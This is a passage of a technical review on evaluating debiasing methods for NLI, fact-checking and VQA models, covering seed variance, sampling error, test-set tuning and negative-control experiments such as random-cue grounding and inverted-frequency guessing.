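Comparisons with copied figures, however, do not keep the base model constant. Zhao and colleagues used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their main comparison does not list the base models behind the other results. On Waterbirds, their method reached 90.8%, compared with 89.9% for the best rival that also works without group labels. A different base model could easily account for that 0.9-point lead. Their comparison with ordinary training in their own code is much more convincing, because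 the ordinary model reached only 75.0%. This result supports the claim that the method improves on ordinary training, but not the claim that it is better than its rivals.

A compromise that takes less work would be to re-run only the ordinary baseline and the two or three strongest competing methods, and to report the original figures beside the new ones. If a re-run scores far below the original result, readers can suspect a poor implementation. If the ordinary baseline improves as much as the competing methods do, they can suspect that the new setup, not the method, produced the higher scores.

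## Random seeds, small test sets and tuning on the test data

Training the same model twice with the same code but different random seeds gives different scores. The seed determines the starting weights of the classifier on top of the pretrained model and the order of the training examples. Changing it usually moves accuracy by a few tenths of a point on ordinary test data, but on some challenge sets it can move accuracy by more than most debiasing methods do.

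### How much scores vary between runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for three epochs each. The models all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in random seed. The table gives their accuracies in percent. The last three rows are subtypes of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

| Test items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
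|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, entailed, lexical overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS, non-entailed, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS, non-entailed, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase added | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
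| Passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Scores vary little between seeds on cases where almost every model succeeds or almost every model fails. Elsewhere, one seed can produce a model that misclassifies every pair in which subject and object are swapped, while another produces a model that classifies two thirds of them correctly. The non-entailed lexical overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a rise from 5% to 55% on them adds 8.3 points to the total score. Most published debiasing gains on HANS are between 4 and 8 points.

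In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) re-implemented several debiasing methods in one codebase and trained each with five seeds. On the same non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, their ordinary BERT scored 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. The next table shows some of their results for models trained on MNLI. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations, and are rough because they assume normally distributed scores.

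| Training | Accuracy | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.9 ± 18.8 | | |
| Confidence regularisation | 53.2 ± 14.2 | +14.3 | −10 to 39 |
| Product of experts | 65.3 ± 4.8 | +26.4 | 3 to 50 |
| Focal loss | 67.4 ± 9.7 | +28.5 | 5 to 52 |
| Focal loss with TinyBERT as the weak model | 75.3 ± 4.8 | +36.4 | 13 to 60 |

The product of experts and the focal loss very probably help on these pairs, but with only five runs the size of the gain is very uncertain. The 14-point gain of confidence regularisation could be due to chance. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. A standard deviation of 18.8 from five runs is compatible with a true value of 11 or 12, and so with the 12 points that McCoy and colleagues found in 100 runs. Newer work on BERT has the same problem, as the large spread in the *UNMASK* results of 2026 shows.

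Seeds matter less on FEVER-Symmetric. Mendelson and Belinkov report 56.0 ± 2.0 for ordinary training and 62.1 ± 1.8 for focal loss, a gain of 6.1 points with an interval of about 3 to 9. Confidence regularisation scored 56.2 ± 2.0, almost the same as ordinary training.

In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on SNLI and MNLI together, with ten seeds each. For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.24 points on MNLI, 0.40 on the SNLI hard subset, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a numerical reasoning stress test. The same test sets were unstable for nearly all the models, including RoBERTa and XLNet. For RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation on the numerical test was 5.25 points.

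Scores therefore vary much less across seeds on hard subsets than on HANS. If debiased models vary as little as ordinary ones on the SNLI hard subset, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues obtained gains of 1.6 and 2.5 points there with BERT, which are three to four times that standard deviation.

### Why MNLI accuracy stays stable

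The 100 models trained by McCoy and colleagues performed similarly on MNLI, both on average and on individual items. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the development items. All 100 models got 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and another 526 wrong, though some of those 526 have doubtful labels.

Two models can have similar MNLI accuracy but differ greatly on examples that contradict the lexical overlap rule, because MNLI contains so few of them. Only 261 training examples contradict the rule, fewer than one in a thousand. If the development set has the same proportion, it contains six or seven. A model that went from getting them all wrong to getting them all right would gain less than 0.1 points.

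The training loss also doesn't distinguish between models that generalize differently. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it has many local minima, meaning sets of weights that no small change improves, and that training favors none of them over the others. The starting weights and the order of examples then determine which one a model reaches. They expect even more variation if pretraining were repeated too.

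Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues examined which of the same 100 models could be joined by a path through the space of weights along which the loss stays low. The models split into two groups, essentially those that did well on non-entailed lexical overlap and those that did badly. The seed thus seems to lead a model to one of two strategies, rather than just making it slightly better or worse.

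The design of the test set then amplifies such differences. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy between runs into an independent part and a covariance part:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The independent part of the variance comes from items whose results change between runs independently of each other. These changes mostly cancel out in a large test set. The covariance part comes from items whose results change together, and adding more items of the same kind does not shrink it. For BERT-base on HANS, the independent part alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, compared with the actual 1.51. On MNLI, it would give 0.18, compared with the actual 0.24. HANS has 30,000 items, but its score varies between runs about as much as if it had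 130 independent ones.

Items that change together across runs mostly come from the same HANS template, but some pairs look quite different. In one pair, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails that the author encouraged the lawyer, while "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail that the senators supported the manager. The two items had a covariance of 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, so BERT apparently got both right in the same five runs and both wrong in the other five. A general reluctance to answer "entailment" cannot explain this, because the correct labels are opposite.

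Seed differences on ordinary test sets often mean much less. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases. Across runs, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar items. Most of the variation came from which test items a run happened to get right. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were 0.09 points better than average on the test set, so picking seeds by validation score gained almost nothing. For BERT-large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were worse than others.

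### Sampling error on the FEVER pairs

A test set is a sample. If Schuster and colleagues had drawn another 239 FEVER pairs and written other counterparts, the same trained model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. Averaging over many seeds does not reduce this sampling error, because every run is tested on the same items.

For a model with 60% accuracy on the 717 generated pairs, the standard error is

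√(0.6 × 0.4 / 717) = 0.018

or about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval extends about 3.6 points in either direction. The weighting method raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%, and each of these scores lies within the other's interval.

Comparing the intervals is too strict, however, because both models answered the same items. McNemar's test looks only at the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose 144 of the 717 items, or 20%, change in this way. For a net gain of 24 items, or 3.3 points, the debiased model has to gain 84 and lose 60. The test statistic is

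z = (84 − 60) / √(84 + 60) = 2.0

This gives a p-value of 0.046, or 0.055 with the usual continuity correction, so the gain is borderline. The result depends on how many items change.

| Share of items that change | Gained / lost | Gain | 95% interval | p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 / 24 | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 84 / 60 | 3.3 | 0.1 to 6.6 | 0.046 |
| 30% | 120 / 96 | 3.3 | −0.7 to 7.4 | 0.10 |

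The published accuracies aren't enough to calculate the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right, but a file with each model's answers would be. The share would be 48% if the models' errors were independent. Two of McCoy and colleagues' models, which differed only in seed, disagreed on 7% of MNLI items. Disagreement is probably greater on a set where accuracy is near 60%.

These calculations also treat the 717 pairs as independent, but they come in groups of three that share claims and evidence. An obscure topic or an awkward sentence can make a whole group difficult, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the standard error at 60% accuracy rises from 1.8 to 2.3 points. The dependence can also make a score more stable, because a model that uses only the claim always gets exactly one of the two pairs with the handwritten claim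 right. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs, and recalculating the gain each time, would account for both effects.

Seed noise adds to this. Mendelson and Belinkov found a standard deviation of two points across seeds, so the difference between two single runs has a total standard error of roughly 3 points, about as much as the weighting method gained. Utama and colleagues later found a gain of 3.8 points for the same method over five runs, which makes a lucky seed an unlikely explanation. But they used the same test pairs, so the method may still just happen to suit these particular claims.

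The 9.8-point gain that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report is about three times the total standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even though they give no standard deviations for FEVER.

HANS has 30,000 items, so the ordinary sampling error is only about 0.3 points. But the items come from only 30 templates, and average accuracy on the non-entailed ones ranges from almost 0% to 45%. A different set of templates could therefore give a clearly different overall score, and generating more sentences from each template wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

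### Choosing settings when only the test set shows the shift

Most debiasing methods have a setting for how strongly they act against the cue. Researchers normally choose settings by accuracy on a validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. This favours not debiasing, because the cue still helps predict the labels in such data. In the focal loss results of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, for example, BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI fell as they raised γ, which controls the strength of debiasing. Choosing γ by that accuracy would therefore lead to ordinary training.

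Zhou and colleagues saved BERT every 500 steps during training to check how closely its accuracy on ordinary validation data tracked its accuracy on the challenge sets. Accuracies on MNLI and SNLI had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other, but much lower ones with accuracies on the challenge sets. On the numerical test, accuracy could differ dramatically between neighbouring checkpoints while MNLI accuracy barely changed, so the choice of when to stop training can also affect the reported score.

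HANS came without a development set, so researchers who wanted to tune a method for it had only the test set. Clark and colleagues selected their models on test data, as others had done with VQA-CP. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues first reported the focal loss with the default, untuned γ = 2. Then, to make the comparison with Clark and colleagues fair, they tried 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and kept γ = 3, which had the best HANS score. This raised accuracy from 69.26 ± 0.2 to 71.95 ± 1.4.

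Part of such an increase can be luck. If five settings were equally good and each score averaged four runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs, the best of the five scores would be about 1.1 points above the settings' true level on average. With single runs, it would be 2.2 points above. The observed increase of 2.7 points is larger than either figure, and stronger debiasing should help on HANS, so γ = 3 probably is better there. However, the score at γ = 3 estimates what the method achieves when somebody has labelled examples of how the test differs from the training data. When nobody knows the difference, the score at γ = 2 is the relevant estimate.

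Ordinary training also benefits from such examples. Zhou and colleagues split each challenge set, using 80% only to choose the best checkpoint of an ordinary BERT-base and 20% for testing. The table compares this with choosing the checkpoint on MNLI.

| Test set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the challenge set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard subset | 80.9 | 81.0 | +0.1 |
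| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | +2.7 |
| Stress test for word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | +6.1 |
| Stress test for numbers | 41.1 | 48.2 | +7.1 |

On HANS, the ordinary model gained 2.7 points from selection without any debiasing, as much as the focal loss gained from tuning γ. The two parts of HANS share templates, so selecting on one part was almost as informative as selecting on the test set itself. A tuned method therefore needs a baseline tuned on the same data. On the SNLI hard subset, selection hardly mattered, probably because its items resemble ordinary ones.

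Scores still varied between seeds with better selection. The standard deviation stayed at about 1.5 points on HANS and rose from 0.9 to 2.7 points on the word-overlap test.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the setting in advance, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did at first, or by reporting the scores for every value tried, so readers can see whether the gain depends on one lucky choice. They can also tune properly on a separate development set with the same kind of shift, but the gain then depends on knowing the shift in advance.

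### Training on symmetric examples

Such a development set can also serve as training data. Schuster and colleagues had kept their first symmetric set for testing only, because it was small. The later version has 708 pairs for tuning. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) used these pairs to fine-tune models already trained on FEVER, then tested the models on the remaining 712 pairs.

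Continued training on so few examples can overwrite what the model learned before. To limit this, they applied elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for the original task:

loss = loss on the new examples + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on FEVER, and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose λ, the learning rate and the number of epochs by cross-validation on the 708 pairs. They trained each model from five initialisations, and the table gives the averages for BERT-base.

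| Use of the 708 symmetric pairs | FEVER | Symmetric test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.88 | 74.77 |
| Mixed into the FEVER training data | 86.87 | 79.24 |
| Continued training | 78.82 | 87.07 |
| Continued training with EWC | 82.23 | 85.11 |

Continued training raised accuracy by 12.3 points on the symmetric pairs but lowered it by 8.1 on FEVER. EWC reduced the FEVER loss by 3.4 points and the symmetric gain by 2.0. Mixing the pairs into the training data raised symmetric accuracy by 4.5 points without lowering the FEVER score, although the pairs made up less than 1% of the data. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the loss on FEVER partly to the labels, since the symmetric pairs include no NOT ENOUGH INFO examples.

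These gains are larger than most of those from changing the loss, but they support a different claim. A product of experts trained only on FEVER must improve on the symmetric pairs without having seen any. A model trained on 708 of them can also learn that such pairs have only two labels, that their evidence may contradict well-known facts, and that a match between certain words in the claim and evidence helps predict the label. All of this helps on the other 712 pairs, which were written in the same way, but may not help much elsewhere.

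It probably did not learn to invert the cue. Both 708 and 712 are multiples of four, and 712 is not a multiple of three, which suggests that this version keeps the original pair in each group. The claims would then be balanced, and inverting the cue would not help. The easier original pairs would also help explain why ordinary BERT scores higher on version 2 than on version 1, but not why BERT scored 74.8% here and 64.4% in the experiments of Utama and colleagues.

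Somebody who needs a fact-checking model and can write several hundred balanced examples may well be better off training on them. Thorne and Vlachos also combine the two approaches, and report improvements from adding continued training to a product of experts and to the focal loss.

### When the cue is also in the validation data

Image researchers often avoid the selection problem by using validation data with many examples that contradict the cue, but data collected in the same way as the training set will contain few such examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) therefore re-implemented five correction methods for image classifiers and tested them with little data and a very strong cue that was also present in the validation split. In one of their datasets, the classifier has to recognise smiling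 faces, and a watermark is usually bolder on the smiling ones.

They found that model selection and tuning were unreliable because so few examples contradicted the cue. Suppose, for example, that a validation set has 500 images and the cue fits 98% of them. Ten images contradict it, five for each label. One changed answer then moves accuracy on one of these groups of five by 20 points, and average accuracy over all four combinations of label and cue by 5 points. A difference of this size between two settings would often be due to chance. Overall accuracy is steadier, but a model that relies entirely on the cue can reach 98%.

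Four of the five methods also require labels that show which images contain the cue. Deep Feature Reweighting, for example, retrains the classifier's last layer on a set in which every combination of class label and cue is equally common, so the rarest combination limits the size of the set. Delzer and Bender tested these methods with the true labels and again with labels from an automatic tool. The tool, which groups images by the regions that influenced the classifier's decisions, had difficulty with complex features and very rare groups.

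The most consistently effective method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't need such labels. It changes each image just enough to reverse the classifier's answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the new image keeps its old label and joins the training data. The share of changed images on which teacher and classifier agree can also guide model selection without any examples that go against the cue. However, the teacher provides information that the other methods don't have. It is meant to be a human expert or, in experiments, a second model without the bias. Bender also helped develop the method, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

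The study covers images, so its results may not transfer to text models such as BERT. But its setting is closer to most practical uses than one in which researchers can tune on HANS. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmark studies, including Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), that compared many methods under standard conditions. The results were mixed, and ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the methods designed to improve on it.

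## Control experiments in which uninformative methods also gain

Even when a method beats a well-trained baseline by too much to be luck, the gain may have a different cause from the one claimed. Researchers can test the claimed cause with a negative control, in which they remove the ingredient that supposedly produces the gain and keep everything else the same. For example, if a method trains a model to use the image regions that people consider important, the control uses the same training with randomly chosen regions.

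If the gain disappears in the control, the ingredient mattered. If the whole gain remains, the ingredient was unnecessary, and the cause must be something the method and the control share, such as additional training or a general shift towards one answer. If part of the gain remains, the difference between the method and the control estimates how much the ingredient added.

Two studies from 2020, with three authors in common, applied this idea to VQA-CP v2.

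### Guessing from inverted answer frequencies

In VQA-CP v2, answers that are common for a question type in training are rare for that type in the test set, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues exploited this with a method that ignores the image. It assigns each question to one of 65 types by its opening words and counts how often each answer occurs with that type in training. It then guesses each answer with probability inversely proportional to its count. If "no" is nine times as common as "yes" in training for a question type, the method guesses "yes" nine times as often as "no".

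The table compares this method with others. The first column of figures gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP v2 training data, and the last gives accuracy after retraining on VQA v2. UpDn is a standard VQA model from 2018.

| Method | Held-out training data | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
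| Learned-Mixin +H, as published | | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| Guessing from training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
| Guessing from inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| UpDn, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
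| UpDn, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

Guessing from inverted answer frequencies beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions (best published score 72.78%) and number questions (31.12%). It was almost never right on "other" questions, because they have about 1,100 possible answers and the inverted counts favour the rare ones.

The masking method takes an ordinary UpDn model, blocks its highest-scoring answer and uses the second choice. This nearly doubled accuracy on yes/no questions, from 42.98% to 82.44%, and halved accuracy on "other" questions. Overall test accuracy still rose by 1.8 points, but accuracy on the held-out training questions fell by more than half.

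The two yes/no scores add up to 125%, probably because VQA scoring gives full credit to any answer that at least three of ten annotators gave, so both "yes" and "no" can be correct for the same question. If the model's top two answers to these questions are always "yes" and "no", picking one at random would score about 63%. The ordinary model scores far below that, and the best published method scores about ten points above it.

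The random-image regulariser resembles real debiasing methods more closely. During training, each question also appears with an image from a different question, and the loss becomes

loss = ordinary loss + λ · p(correct answer | question, wrong image)

The model reached its best overall test score, 55.37%, with λ = 12, above all the published results in the comparison. Accuracy on the held-out training questions fell from 64.73% to 54.24%, and accuracy on "other" test questions hardly changed.

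Unlike guessing, this method has a sensible aim, since a model should not be confident when the image doesn't fit the question. But besides lowering confidence, the extra term rewards the model for ranking the usual answer below its alternatives, so a large λ can teach the model to invert the cue.

### How retraining hid the loss

To check that their methods did no harm on ordinary data, most researchers had trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested that copy. VQA v2 is balanced, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common for most types of question, and inverting nearly equal frequencies changes very little. A method that inverts a strong cue when the model is trained on VQA-CP v2 can therefore appear harmless when the model is trained on VQA v2.

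The guessing methods lowered accuracy much more on the held-out VQA-CP v2 questions than after retraining on VQA v2. Inverting the frequencies lowered yes/no accuracy from 70.10% to 55.36% on the held-out questions, but only from 65.55% to 64.11% after retraining. The random-image regulariser with λ = 12 lowered overall accuracy by 10.5 points on the held-out questions and by 2.7 points after retraining. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both the held-out questions and the test set.

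They also recommend analysing only the "other" questions, where neither guessing nor masking works. The next table gives results for models trained and tested on these questions alone. The first three methods are published, and each is compared with its own baseline.

| Method | Held-out training data | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |
| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
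| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
| Random images, λ = 4 | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |

These gains are much smaller than the 16.6 points that the random-image regulariser added on the full test set, but inversion cannot easily explain them. The actively seeking and gradient supervision methods improved accuracy on both sets, which a model could not do by inverting the training frequencies.

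The three published methods come from Teney and his co-authors, so other groups' methods had no comparable test here. The baseline, ordinary UpDn, scored 45.96%, higher than gradient supervision at 44.70%. Other methods may do better on "other" questions than their papers suggest, because their developers mostly tuned them for overall accuracy.

The controls show that a model can get a high overall score on VQA-CP v2 without using the image. They don't show that every published method works by inverting the cue, or that none of them improves the answers to harder questions.

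### Visual grounding with random cues

Visual-grounding methods train a model to rely on the image regions that people found relevant to a question, and their developers attributed the gains on VQA-CP v2 to this reliance. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested two such methods, HINT and SCR. Both use the model's sensitivity to a region, meaning how much the probability of an answer changes when the region's features change slightly.

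HINT ranks the regions by sensitivity and penalises the model if this ranking differs from the ranking by human attention. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one. HINT took its human cues from attention maps, which exist for 9% of the data, and SCR took its cues from people's written explanations of their answers.

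In one control, Shrestha and colleagues replaced each importance score s with 1 − s, so the model learned to use the irrelevant regions. In others, they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch. All versions started from the same kind of trained UpDn model, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
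| HINT, human cues | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 48.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 48.1 | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 49.2 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 49.1 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty on all answers, 1% of data | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Redrawing the random scores in every epoch gave practically the same results. The overall gains were eight to nine points, and the choice of cues changed them by at most 0.2 points.

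To test these differences, the researchers compared average accuracies on 5,000 subsets of the test questions. Every version differed significantly from ordinary training, but the p-values between versions of the same method were all 0.3 or higher. The differences between versions are too small for the human cues to explain much of the overall gain, although these p-values don't prove that the versions are equal.

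The cues did change which questions the models got right. HINT with human cues and each of the other HINT versions were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the questions, compared with 94% to 97% for pairs of the other versions.

SCR scored 2.9 points higher with human cues than with fixed random cues on "other" questions, but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. These differences nearly cancel out in the overall score. The significance tests covered only overall accuracy, so the advantage on "other" questions may be partly chance. On those questions, SCR with human cues scored just 0.8 points above ordinary training.

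Almost all of the overall gain came from yes/no questions. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set, so anything that weakens the model's preference for "no" should help. HINT with human cues scored 65.2% on these questions, close to the 63% estimated for tossing a coin.

### A penalty that uses no cues

If weakening the preference is enough, then a method without any cues should also work. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning UpDn with a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether they are right or wrong:

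loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ · BCE(scores, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the ordinary loss for a model that gives each answer a separate score between 0 and 1. The model reached 48.9% with a fixed 1% of the training data and 48.2% with all of it.

The gradient shows why this could work. If an answer has score p and label a, training pushes its raw score down with strength (1 + λ)p − a. The penalty contributes λp, so it pushes hardest on the answers the model scores highest. But if training continued until the loss stopped falling, a sufficiently flexible model would just divide every score by 1 + λ, without changing the ranking of answers. The gain therefore probably depends on stopping before that point. The reported results are from the eighth epoch of fine-tuning.

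Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR work by making the model forget the answer frequencies in the training data. Consistent with this, training with human cues reduced accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training data from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. Shrestha and colleagues expect a model with proper visual grounding to improve on both training and test data. This expectation may be too strict, since even a well-grounded model would lose the training questions it had previously guessed correctly.

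Another possible cause is the choice of training questions. According to Teney and colleagues, the questions with human attention maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set. All the HINT versions used these questions, so the result with random cues does not rule out this cause. Penalizing all answers produced a similar gain without depending on these questions, so they are not necessary for a gain of this size. Fine-tuning on the same questions with only the ordinary loss would show how much they contributed to HINT's result.

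### Human cues and the measure of grounding

Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding directly. For each correct answer, they checked whether the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant regions according to people. With human cues, 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's passed this check, more than for the other versions of each method. The human cues therefore had some of the intended effect, but most correct answers failed the check.

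A second measure, the rank correlation between sensitivity and human importance, gave mixed results, with all values close to zero. The correlation was 0.01 for ordinary UpDn, 0.10 for HINT with human cues and 0.05 to 0.06 for HINT with random cues. For SCR, it was higher with irrelevant cues (0.06) than with relevant ones (0.03).

Sensitivity is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) compared such importance scores with human ones across millions of predictions. A close match was associated with correct answers only when the scores were also faithful, meaning that keeping or removing the regions scored as important had the expected effect on the model's confidence.

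### Replies to the negative result

*VisFIS* also responds to Shrestha and colleagues, because it proposes a grounding method and tests it with the same control. The method trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone and to be uncertain when given only unimportant ones. It also penalises sensitivity to unimportant regions and rewards agreement between the model's importance scores and the human ones.

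Ying and colleagues split three datasets to test each trained model on both ordinary and shifted data. They chose models using ordinary development data and, for VQA-HAT, reported results only for "other" questions. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test sets with UpDn.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden during training | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
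| HINT's loss | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR's loss | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

HINT and SCR scored within 1.4 points of ordinary training in all three columns, so their large gains on VQA-CP v2 did not reappear. VisFIS improved accuracy with human cues and lowered it with random ones.

A control that harms the model makes the ingredient being tested look more useful than it is. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of synthetic images, VisFIS scored 10.5 points higher with human cues than with random ones, probably in part because random cues teach the model to ignore regions it needs. Hiding random regions during training requires no human cues and did no such harm there. VisFIS with human cues scored 4.7 points higher than this second control, which is a more reasonable estimate of what the cues added.

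Reich and Schultz (2024) raise a different objection in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. They argue that human cues had little chance to help in earlier experiments because the model often did not receive the relevant objects. UpDn gets a list of objects from a separate detector, and only 30% of the questions in the GQA training data came with all the objects they required. Matching cues to objects by location alone marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant on average, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

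Reich and Schultz corrected the training input and the cues, then tested on questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. On shifted data, ordinary training on the corrected input reached 62.54%, HINT 64.17%, SCR 64.34% and VisFIS 68.84%. With the uncorrected data, the scores were, in the same order, 55.92%, 54.83%, 56.13% and 57.60%. HINT went from slightly harmful to slightly helpful, and VisFIS's advantage over ordinary training rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points. On VQA-HAT, they found no consistent benefit, possibly because its image annotations are much sparser.

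Reich and Schultz offer a plausible reason why human cues added so little in 2020, and evidence that better cues can help. But their findings do not explain the original gains of HINT and SCR, which random cues also produced.

### VQA research after 2020

Both replies followed much of the recommended protocol, but other researchers often did not. *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022) acknowledges in its limitations section that its method relies on the known inverse split and that the researchers chose the checkpoint on the test set. According to *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022), nearly all methods for VQA-CP v2 used the test set to select models. That paper introduces a successor benchmark that tests several kinds of cue, so a method designed around the opening words of a question should have a smaller advantage.

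*Adaptive loose optimization for robust question answering* (2023) adds GQA-OOD as another shifted test set but still uses VQA v2 to measure in-distribution accuracy. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA and reports VQA v2 results separately.

Some papers also still interpret the results in much the same way. *Causal Reasoning through Two Layers of Cognition for Improving Generalization* (2023) treats similar answer frequencies in the predictions and the test set as a sign of successful debiasing. On yes/no questions, guessing from inverted frequencies would also produce this similarity. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) treats drops on VQA-CP as a direct measure of shortcut learning and lists HINT among the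 methods that encourage grounding.

### Controls for HANS and FEVER-Symmetric

HANS is less vulnerable to guessing than VQA-CP v2 because a rule that uses only word overlap cannot score above 50%. On the three generated FEVER pairs, however, a model can gain by inverting the cue.

Published ablations for text come close to a negative control. Utama and colleagues gradually made the weights of the training examples more equal, and the gain on PAWS, the challenge set for Quora question pairs, shrank and then disappeared. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) also reports near-baseline results when the main model's examples are not reweighted. These experiments show that unequal weights are necessary for the gain, but not that the weights have to depend on the cue.

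A stricter control would shuffle the bias-only model's probabilities among training examples with the same label. This would keep the same spread of weights, but examples with misleading cues would no longer get more weight than others. If accuracy on HANS still rose, the bias-only model's ability to identify those examples could not be the reason.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) studies a different kind of training effect but uses similarly designed controls. All its control models train on the same prompts, in the same order and for the same length of time, and only the target answers differ. One control also keeps the overall frequency of each answer word the same, which rules out word frequency as the cause.

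Confidence regularisation already has a partial control of this kind. Training on the teacher's unflattened probabilities, which contain no information from the bias-only model, produced about 40% of the method's gain on HANS.

Another useful control for HANS would be to raise the threshold at which an ordinary BERT predicts "entailment" and change nothing else. If this improved accuracy as much as debiasing does, the gain from debiasing would not be evidence of better inference.

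### Similar controls with newer models

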